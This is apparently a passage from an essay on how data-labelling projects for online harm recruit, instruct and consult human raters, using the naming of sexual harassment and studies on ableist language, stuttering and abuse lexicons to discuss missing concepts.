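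Recruitment channels also restrict who applies. Phutane and colleagues used Prolific, and all their participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English. Chance and colleagues advertised through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, partly to reach people who already knew about AI research. That makes sense for a difficult task, but such people may have little in common with a Black teenager whose posts keep disappearing. Táíwò describes the same kind of selection in his own career.

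González Barman and colleagues doubt that collecting feedback from a chatbot's users avoids the problem, even though anyone can click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They expect ChatGPT's users to be younger and better educated than the general public, and some people may be more inclined than others to give feedback. A woman who leaves a platform because of abuse can't give its developers any feedback there.

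ALTO's organisations can probably reach people whom a website like Prolific would miss. However, women who join or work for an organisation that campaigns against online violence are likely to share an outlook that other women in Kenya or Jordan don't. That helps if the designer wants knowledge of the harm, but it is a disadvantage if she wants to know what Kenyan women think. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their pool of women leaves out some other targets of gendered abuse, including LGBTQ+ people who aren't women.

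### The work falls on people already harmed

Recruiting people because they have suffered a harm means asking them to read more examples of it. In her master's thesis, *Assymetric Epistemic Labor as Hermeneutical Injustice*, Owens (2019) argues that the effort of making sense of oppression is itself part of hermeneutical injustice. She accepts Mason's point that Carmita Wood understood much of what was happening to her. But Wood had to work it out without the help other people get when their culture already understands their problems. If her workplace had recognised sexual harassment, she might simply have reported the professor.

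Owens adds that marginalised people often have to reinvent concepts that others like them have already developed, because those concepts don't circulate. She expects this to be worst for groups whose members live scattered among everyone else, such as women and many disabled people. Having to reinvent concepts leaves people with less choice about what to spend their mental effort on.

Unlike the work in Owens's cases, annotation is voluntary and paid, and a good dataset might save later victims some of the work. But recruitment can concentrate the work on very few people. Suppose the firm has 100 raters, ten of them concept-holders, and needs three labels for each of the 900 remarks that aren't openly abusive. That is 27 labels each if all the raters share the work, but 270 each if only the concept-holders do it, and they are the people who find the remarks most painful to read.

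Pay doesn't always reflect this. In the slur study, raters received a $45 gift card for answering up to seven questions about each of 100 posts, or about six cents an answer. Of the 54 people who filled in the first survey, 21 completed the task. The study doesn't show how many of the others dropped out because of the content, but at least eight had second thoughts after the first survey, before they saw the posts.

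Some projects try to limit the harm. Zhang and colleagues trained their raters to recognise the signs of trauma before labelling began. They also used active learning, in which a model helps select the most informative items, so the raters labelled only about 16 per cent of the roughly 19,000 items collected. Lameiro and colleagues encouraged their raters to take breaks, told them they could stop at any time without penalty, and treated them as members of the research team. These measures seem humane and not very expensive, at least for a small dataset. They don't fully address Owens's complaint, because a trans rater who would rather check recipes may still find the available jobs are about transphobia.

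### The case for mixing perspectives

A designer who doesn't know which concept is missing can't recruit for it, but she can recruit widely and hope that somebody has it. González Barman and colleagues defend this pluralism with ideas from the philosophy of science. One is that comparing viewpoints exposes assumptions that go unnoticed within any single viewpoint. For example, primatologists long explained social hierarchies mainly by what males did, and the active role of females became apparent only when more women entered the field.

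On this view, a rater may have strong and one-sided opinions, because the balance comes from combining her views with those of other raters. González Barman and colleagues also want a diverse panel to write the guidelines. They argue that even well-meaning developers in Silicon Valley can consider other perspectives only as far as they can conceive of them, which is a fair description of a hermeneutical gap.

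However, the philosophers this argument draws on, such as Helen Longino, think that diversity improves knowledge when people discuss and criticise one another's claims. The primatologists did this by publishing papers and arguing about them, but raters usually work alone, and software adds up their answers. A panel that debates the guidelines would fit the theory much better than votes from a more varied group of raters.

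González Barman and colleagues suggest starting with pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups, to see how much this changes a model's behaviour. The experiment would be worthwhile, but with majority voting the change might be small. If the firm raised the share of its raters who have the concept from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that a panel of five flagged a harassing remark would rise only from 4 to 11 per cent.

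Pluralists also have to decide whose perspectives to leave out. González Barman and colleagues don't want racist or sexist values to influence the guidelines, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting limits. But somebody has to recognise a value as sexist before excluding it. The Declaration, adopted in 1948, already existed at the time of Wood's case, and it did not help the official recognise what the professor had done.

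The most common worry about recruiting raters by identity is that one person ends up speaking for a whole group. Chance and colleagues say that a main aim of their study was to refute the idea that a few members can represent a community's opinions. The worry is serious if the designer treats the recruits as representatives, since four trans and nonbinary raters have no mandate to decide what all trans people should see online. It is much less serious if the designer treats them as witnesses, because a person can know what "males" means in certain circles without representing the whole group.

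Companies have a motive to blur this distinction. Coyne warns that developers might advertise their raters as experts or representatives, and so appear to hand them responsibility for the result, while still controlling it by choosing the raters and writing their instructions. A platform could hire three disabled raters, give them a definition of abuse that leaves out patronising remarks, and then announce that disabled people had approved its moderation.

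### When there is nobody to recruit

If nobody has formed the concept, a firm can't recruit raters who have it. The firm of 1973 could still have recruited women who had been through what Wood had. But if each of them had worked alone with the labels "hostile" and "not hostile", they would probably have produced much the same data as everyone else, perhaps with a few more scattered "hostile" labels.

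Farley's group got further because its members talked. Some annotation projects also let raters talk. The ALTO raters met after each of the first two batches, and their disagreements showed that the guidelines didn't cover men insulted with slurs for women. The team changed the definition and had the raters relabel earlier items. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues used surveys and focus groups with members of the trans and nonbinary community to list the ways a chatbot's answers can harm them. They didn't ask for labels at this stage.

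In these projects the recruits helped develop the categories as well as apply them. So far they have mostly refined concepts that somebody already had. None of the projects reports discovering a kind of harm as unfamiliar to its own raters as sexual harassment was to the women who met in 1975. Such a discovery would be hard to prove, because people quickly forget that they ever lacked a concept.

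## Can raters be given the concept, or room to express it?

The women in Lin Farley's group got their concept without recruiting anyone who already had it. A designer can likewise keep her raters and change the task, by telling them more, asking different questions or allowing different answers. This could help raters she would otherwise have replaced, but it also gives her more influence over the labels, and she may be wrong about the harm.

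### Telling raters what counts

The simplest way to give raters a concept is to write it into the guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one belief, for example about what hate speech is, and raters apply it. Descriptive guidelines encourage raters to use their own judgement, so the dataset records their beliefs. Röttger and colleagues advise designers to choose one approach openly, because a platform enforcing a single rule needs different data from a researcher studying opinions.

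Descriptive guidelines would not have closed the gap at the imaginary firm of 1973, because the raters had no opinion about sexual harassment to report. A prescriptive rule might have closed it, for example by also counting a remark as hostile if the speaker has power over someone's job and ties a decision about that job to a private favour. Raters could have applied this rule to the dinner invitation without having heard of sexual harassment.

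But somebody at the firm would have needed the concept to write the rule. The labels would have been just as consistent if the guidelines had said that every mention of food is hostile, so high agreement under prescriptive guidelines shows that the designer wrote clearly but doesn't show that the rule is right.

Raters may also learn the rule without learning the concept. The rule above doesn't cover "Wear that skirt again tomorrow, it makes my day". A rater who flags the dinner invitation but not this remark may have learned only to look for favours. To find out, a designer would have to test her on kinds of harassment that the guidelines leave out, and on harmless remarks that resemble them.

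Telling raters a fact is sometimes enough to change their labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English. These raters were less likely to call such tweets offensive, so the information reduced what looks like amplified harm. It may have corrected a misunderstanding of the dialect, or the raters may have guessed that the researchers wanted leniency.

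For a thesis on trigger warnings, Heineking (2024) tested guidelines on a language model instead of human raters, prompting it to answer as people from different social backgrounds would. The simulated raters agreed more when the prompt discouraged subjectivity. This is weak evidence about people, who may hold to their own views more firmly than a model playing a part.

### Explaining the harm in a particular sentence

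A general definition may mean little to a rater until she sees examples of what it covers. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, studied explanations of single phrases. They had GPT-4o write seven stories of five to eight sentences, each about a person with a different kind of disability doing a job or task. In one, Emily, who is blind, makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment".

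In the first part of the study, 110 disabled people marked phrases they considered ableist, explained why, and rewrote the sentences. All had a degree and some earlier training in disability or diversity. They still agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.18 and 0.40 depending on the story. The team merged their answers into one annotation per story, keeping any phrase that at least two people had picked for a similar reason. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the explanations, and the team checked these line by line against the originals.

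The team also had GPT-4o annotate the stories by itself. In the second part, just over 100 other disabled people compared the two annotations. The team told them that both came from an AI.

Participants agreed with both annotations about equally, 72 per cent of the time on average. When asked which they preferred, 44 per cent chose GPT-4o's, 23 per cent chose the one by disabled people, and the rest had no preference. They liked GPT-4o's plain and consistent style. Some found the other annotation wordy but closer to their own lives.

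The most interesting result for hermeneutical gaps is a comment from a participant in the autism group: "It defined language that always bothered me, but I couldn't explain why." This closely resembles Wood's situation as Fricker describes it, except that an explanation supplied the concept. The published comment doesn't show which of the two annotations the participant meant. Another participant saw nothing ableist in the story at first but came to agree with some of the notes. A third, in the blind group, had learned that people can be ableist without realising it.

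These comments are encouraging, but they don't show that anybody learned to recognise ableism. Smith and colleagues did not give participants new sentences to judge afterwards. They also chose stories that disabled people had already found ableist in a pilot, and the prompt told GPT-4o to highlight "every single phrase or concept" that was ableist, so little in the setup would have led it to report that a sentence was fine. A fluent argument that a harmless sentence was ableist might have persuaded people too. A better test would include some of these mistaken arguments and check whether readers accept them.

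Several participants objected to the exercise itself. One in the Deaf group wanted people to stop forcing one set of "acceptable" language on others, and felt it treated disabled people as victims who need saving. Two in the mental health group thought softer wording hides how hard their lives are. An autistic participant didn't want non-autistic people to make the rules, and someone else found disabled people more resilient than the researchers assumed.

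Participants also disagreed about particular sentences, and only a third called the one about Emily's coffee ableist. The rule keeps a phrase if two people agree on it. This protects people who have the concept but would be outvoted by a majority, because two careless raters are unlikely to give the same reason. It would equally protect two people who share an odd objection. If a company then taught the merged annotation to its raters as fact, a small minority's reading would become the official one.

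Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that people should control the terms that they and others use for their experience. Researchers should therefore start from a community's own vocabulary, and people may refuse labels that don't fit them. This supports the Deaf participant's complaint insofar as it concerns how that participant is described. It helps less with Emily's coffee, where members of one community read the same sentence differently and the rater has to record an answer.

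### Asking raters about their own lives

A designer could also try to remind raters of what they already know, rather than explain a harm to them. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tests one such procedure, AXLE. Before she labels anything, the rater reads a short description of a local conflict, such as a heated meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then talks with her about her own life for up to five turns. It has instructions to cover seven areas without naming them, including class, language, race, disability and how close she is to the people most affected. A language model then turns her answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which she can reread as she works.

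The experiment had 104 raters in Canada and the United States. Half had relevant experience according to Prolific's records; for posts about immigration, that meant having migrated. In each half, 30 raters did the interview and 22 did not. Every rater rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and wrote at least 50 words about each.

All 30 posts were synthetic. The team kept only posts that could pass as ordinary opinion but that someone with direct experience might plausibly read in another way. One says "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The average harm ratings were:

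| Raters | Without interview | With interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Recruited for lack of it | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| All | 2.78 | 3.12 |

Raters recruited for their experience did not rate the posts significantly differently from the other raters (p = 0.61), although they found the posts more relevant to themselves. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because each group had about 50 people and the screening questions were broad. For the posts on gender, for example, the inexperienced group consisted of heterosexual men, and any woman counted as experienced.

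The interview raised the ratings (p = 0.029), and the share of "clearly harmful" answers increased from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent. It also lowered agreement between raters, as Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and the answers to a typical post became more spread out. Both alphas are close to chance, as expected for posts chosen to divide people. On the immigration posts, which more than half of the raters judged, alpha rose very slightly.

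The raters' written reasons changed more than their scores. Two coders read 240 of these reasons, from 24 raters. The share that appealed to the rater's own experience, a group she belonged to, or a way of talking she recognised rose from 21 per cent without the interview to 51 per cent with it. Raters often drew on things the screening had not asked about. Some of the men who judged posts about gender, for instance, wrote about class and the region where they grew up.

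Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's social position is more like a state that the task can activate than a fixed attribute. If so, a tick-box form at recruitment is a poor way to find out what raters know, and some raters whom designers reject for lack of experience may have useful experience of another kind.

### Did the interviewer suggest the answers?

Another possible explanation for the results is that raters who had just talked about their backgrounds with a chatbot guessed that the researchers hoped they would notice harm. Munir and colleagues reply that raters acting on such a guess would have agreed with one another more, whereas the raters in the study agreed less.

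That reply doesn't work. Suppose 100 raters would all give a post a 3, and a hint moves half of them to 4. The average rises to 3.5 and agreement falls, even though nobody has discovered anything about the post.

The results by topic are mixed. Ratings rose most on posts about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33, with raters moving up more or less together. These raters had first read about an online campaign against a bakery that celebrated a minority's religious holiday, which may have brought back real experiences or simply put religious hostility in their minds. On posts about gender, the average barely changed (2.94 to 2.88) but the answers spread out in both directions, which a hint towards harm would not easily explain. Each comparison is small, though, with 12 raters who had the interview and 12 who did not.

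The control group had no story, no conversation and no written account, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. A group that chatted with the bot about commuting for the same length of time would have been useful.

The language model also added something the rater hadn't said in five of the 12 accounts the team checked. A rater who consults such an account is partly consulting the model. Two of the 12 raters ended all ten of their reasons with an identical sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

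The two groups had 60 and 44 raters, and the study made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so a larger study could well find a much smaller effect. Munir and colleagues call the work preliminary and expect the effect to be weaker on ordinary posts.

Higher ratings are also not necessarily better. The hometown post has no established correct rating, and the team chose posts that it believed could carry a hidden meaning. Some raters cited their own experience to justify a lower rating.

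### A dormant concept or an absent one

Even if the effect is real, an interview can bring out only what a rater already knows, so it can remedy only the kind of gap where people know a concept but don't apply it.

If someone had interviewed Carmita Wood in 1973, she might have described taking the stairs to avoid the professor, then flagged the dinner invitation a minute later because it reminded her of him. That label would have been valuable, but her reason ("it sounds like someone I work with") would have meant little to a designer who also lacked the concept. A rater with no such experience would have had no similar memory to prompt a flag.

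An experiment could test whether raters' concept of the harm is dormant or absent. Some raters would do an interview, others would read a paragraph that explains the harm, and a third group would do neither. All would then sort pairs of nearly identical remarks, such as the dinner invitation from the man who decides on transfers and the one from a fellow applicant. If the interview alone made raters better at telling the pairs apart, the concept was probably dormant. If only the explanation helped, it was probably absent. AXLE measured how harmful raters found the posts, and those ratings can rise without raters getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

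Designers can also ask raters about their experience while they are labelling. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts. The workers noted which parts of their background seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a brief explanation. Five also gave interviews. Some workers became more aware of the limits of their view and some changed their minds, but the questions could also leave them feeling exposed.

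This small study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether reflection improves labels. One advantage of its format over ToxiREX's is that Arzberger and colleagues collected an explanation for every judgement, including those of workers who saw nothing unfair. In ToxiREX, raters explained a comment only if they thought it might be toxic.

### Letting raters say what they noticed

A rater who recognises a harm still needs an answer format that can express it. In AXLE, one in six written reasons described two or more ways of reading the post, both with and without the interview. The rater then had to turn those readings into a single number from 1 to 5.

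Free text lets raters describe a harm they have no name for, but whoever reads the answers must then recognise it. A designer without the concept may mistake an answer such as "he'd have to be a brave man to say that to my sister" for a joke. Free text also takes a long time to write and longer to analyse, so few projects could ask for it on every item.

An option to decline is easier to provide. Cercas Curry and colleagues wanted raters to be able to say that they lack the experience to judge an item. But a single "cannot judge" button would combine different reasons for declining. One rater may not know who the speaker is, while another may feel that a remark is nasty but be unable to explain why. The second kind of answer is valuable when a concept is missing, so it should have its own button, perhaps labelled "something seems wrong, but I can't say what".

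Suppose the firm had offered this option in 1973. Three raters label each remark, and each rater picks the option for 30 per cent of the 40 harassing remarks and 5 per cent of the 860 ordinary ones. If the firm then reviewed every remark for which at least two raters had picked the option, it would find about nine harassing remarks and six ordinary ones. Fifteen remarks are few enough to discuss in an afternoon, and most would be harassment that the labels "hostile" and "not hostile" had hidden completely. This result depends on raters feeling uneasy about harassing remarks more often than about ordinary ones, which is more likely if some of the raters have been harassed themselves.

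### Writing the categories with the people concerned

Designers can also let the affected community help choose the labels. The best-documented example concerns stuttering. People who stutter rarely do the labelling, so the difficulty is similar, even though stuttering is not a harm that one person does to another.

Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, began with Sep-28k, a collection of more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Trained labellers, who apparently didn't stutter, had marked five kinds of event, including prolonged sounds and blocks, which are stuttered pauses. Two researchers who stutter later reviewed 2,621 clips, prioritising those on which the labellers had been unanimous, and changed the labels of more than a quarter. Across the five kinds of event, there were 939 cases where the original labels recorded an event that the researchers did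 not hear, and 352 where the labels lacked one that the researchers did hear.

So people without experience of stuttering mostly over-reported it, much as out-group raters in ModelCitizens mostly over-reported harm. Charan, one of the two people who corrected the labels, complained that the labellers had followed "a rigid playbook" in which every "um" counted as stuttering. He listens for a strained voice and for breathing, but he could not turn this into a measurement, which suggests that some of what he knows would be hard to put into guidelines.

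Tang and colleagues nevertheless wrote new guidelines with Charan and another AI specialist who stutters, and revised them with two speech therapists. Four people who stutter then reviewed the labels on recordings of their own voices. The guidelines tell labellers to pay attention to breathing and pauses. Labellers mark events in a transcript rather than giving one yes or no for a whole clip, so they can show where in a word the speaker got stuck. Charan had also wanted longer clips, since three seconds can be too short to tell "um" from "I'm".

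The participants still disagreed, for example about whether a speaker had blocked on the word "shopping" or repeated its first sound. Some of the evidence also isn't in the recording, because Charan can hide a stutter so well that only he knows where the "small catch" was. The comparison with the old labels uses what the two researchers heard as the standard. That seems fair, since they both stutter, but another person who stutters might have corrected the clips differently.

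To recognise some harms, raters need to see more than the text itself. One example is erasure, in which a text leaves out or plays down people or their history, because raters can't tell from the text alone what is missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that practitioners must define erasure for their own setting before they can measure it, and they list six things the definition must specify.

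Suppose a program summarises a meeting and omits what one employee said. The designers would have to name the target (her contribution), the text they are examining (the summary), the knowledge it should reflect (the meeting), a better alternative (a summary that mentions her) and how the actual summary plays her down (by omission). They would also have to name a social pattern that the summary should not reproduce, such as a habit of ignoring what women say in meetings. Whatever concepts a rater has, she can't detect the omission without the meeting transcript.

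The social pattern is the component that makes the omission a harm and not just a poor summary, so the choice of pattern depends on the designers' values. The definition by Liu and colleagues requires designers to write the pattern down, which lets others dispute it, but designers can't write down a pattern they have never noticed.

Raters seldom have a say in such choices. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied companies that label images and found that clients and managers impose the categories on raters as instructions. A rater in this position may see that a category is wrong but have nobody to tell.

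*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes an alternative at Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds online safety datasets with people who have faced or fought the harms. In weekly video calls, eight to ten contributors from feminist media organisations added terms of abuse to a shared spreadsheet and recorded how severe each term is, whether people also use it casually, and why it is a problem. The list has more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English.

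Tattle's contributors had much more freedom than ordinary raters, but not complete freedom. For a second project, they wrote prompts in Hindi to test whether chatbots respond safely. The project was part of a larger benchmark with 12 hazard categories, run by the consortium that paid for the work. The contributors helped choose sex-related crimes as one of the two categories they would cover. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle is still working out whose views should shape decisions about a dataset and what rights contributors have over it.

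### From a feeling to a public concept

Better guidelines and labels can spread a concept only after someone has developed it. *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice* (Fürst, 2023) describes how the victims of a harm can develop a concept for it in two steps, with the naming of sexual harassment as the main example.

They start from what philosophers call a phenomenal concept, a concept of what an experience is like. People get one by having the experience and paying attention to it. Wood could presumably think of *that feeling* when the professor came near her, even though she had no word for it. Such a concept is almost impossible to pass on directly, because it depends on having had the feeling.

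The first step is to compare experiences. One woman describes the feeling in terms of feelings her listener knows, such as unease or intimidation, and says what the man did to cause it. The listener recognises it from her own life. Both women now have a concept of *the feeling that this sort of behaviour typically causes in people like us*. They know that they share the experience and know what causes it, and each has more reason to trust her own reaction. Fürst quotes Pohlhaus's view that a concept only one person could follow is not really a concept. That objection doesn't apply to the women's shared concept, because each can check her use of it against the other's.

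In the second step, the group looks for a public concept, one that people can learn without having had the feeling. Fürst quotes Brownmiller's account of eight people in an office planning posters for the speak-out. They wanted a term that covered subtle as well as blatant behaviour. They tried "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none seemed right, and then someone thought of "harassment".

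Fürst thinks that neighbouring concepts help even when people reject them. "Exploitation", for example, draws attention to the man's power. The feeling then serves as a check on each candidate. "He tried to kiss me" describes the behaviour correctly but would also fit a flirtation, and it leaves out the sense of threat. Sometimes the group can stretch an existing concept instead of coining a new one, as when people extended "bullying" from schools to workplaces. (Haslam's worry about concept creep applies to exactly this kind of extension.)

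The account plausibly describes what happened, but it may rely too heavily on the feeling. People who dread the dentist also share a feeling with a common cause, yet a dentist who fills a tooth does not wrong them. The professor's conduct is wrong for some other reason, such as his use of his position. Fürst allows for this when she says that only the public concept captures the wrong fully. A shared feeling is therefore a good reason to look for a concept, but a much weaker reason to believe that the one people settle on is right.

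Fürst doesn't think victims should have to do all this alone. People who haven't had the experience can grasp part of it through similar experiences of their own, and those with money and power could give victims occasions to meet. She suspects that the main obstacle is their lack of interest.

### What a labelling project could host

A labelling project could easily host the first step, since it already pays people to react to examples. The option "something seems wrong, but I can't say what" would produce a list of remarks to discuss and show which raters reacted to the same ones. The firm could invite those raters to meet, preferably without a manager in the room, and ask them what the remarks felt like and who might say such things to whom.

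The cost would be moderate. Tattle developed its Hindi prompts in six 90-minute workshops. A similar series with eight raters would take 72 hours of paid time. If a label takes 20 seconds, the same money would buy about 13,000 labels, a ninth of the 117,000 that the firm would need to find a hidden minority of raters who have the concept through statistics alone. Those labels would also give the firm only a list of suspicious remarks, whereas the meetings might produce an explanation. The meetings might equally produce nothing, because new concepts can't be produced on schedule.

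The second step could begin in the same meetings. The group would propose names and definitions and test them on the firm's remarks, including ones that had bothered nobody. Raters who hadn't attended would then get the definition and sort pairs of similar remarks. If they could do this reliably, the concept would be public in Fürst's sense, because people could use it without having had the experience. This would not show whether the remarks do any damage.

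Other parts of what happened in 1975 are harder to reproduce. Members of Farley's group trusted one another enough to tell stories they had never told anyone. Crowd workers on a website are usually strangers who compete for the same jobs, and a worker who fears for her approval rating has good reason to keep such a story to herself. The philosopher Rae Langton, whom Fürst quotes, adds that feminists had to build the social and legal momentum "to make the name stick". A dataset can't do that, although a large platform that trained its moderation on a new definition might impose it on millions of users before anyone outside the platform could object.

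Raters would also need the firm's approval to add a definition to the guidelines, whereas Farley's group did not need Cornell's approval to hold its speak-out. If the raters' meetings produced a definition of sexual harassment, the firm's managers would have to decide whether to include it, even though some of the remarks that fitted it would be their own.
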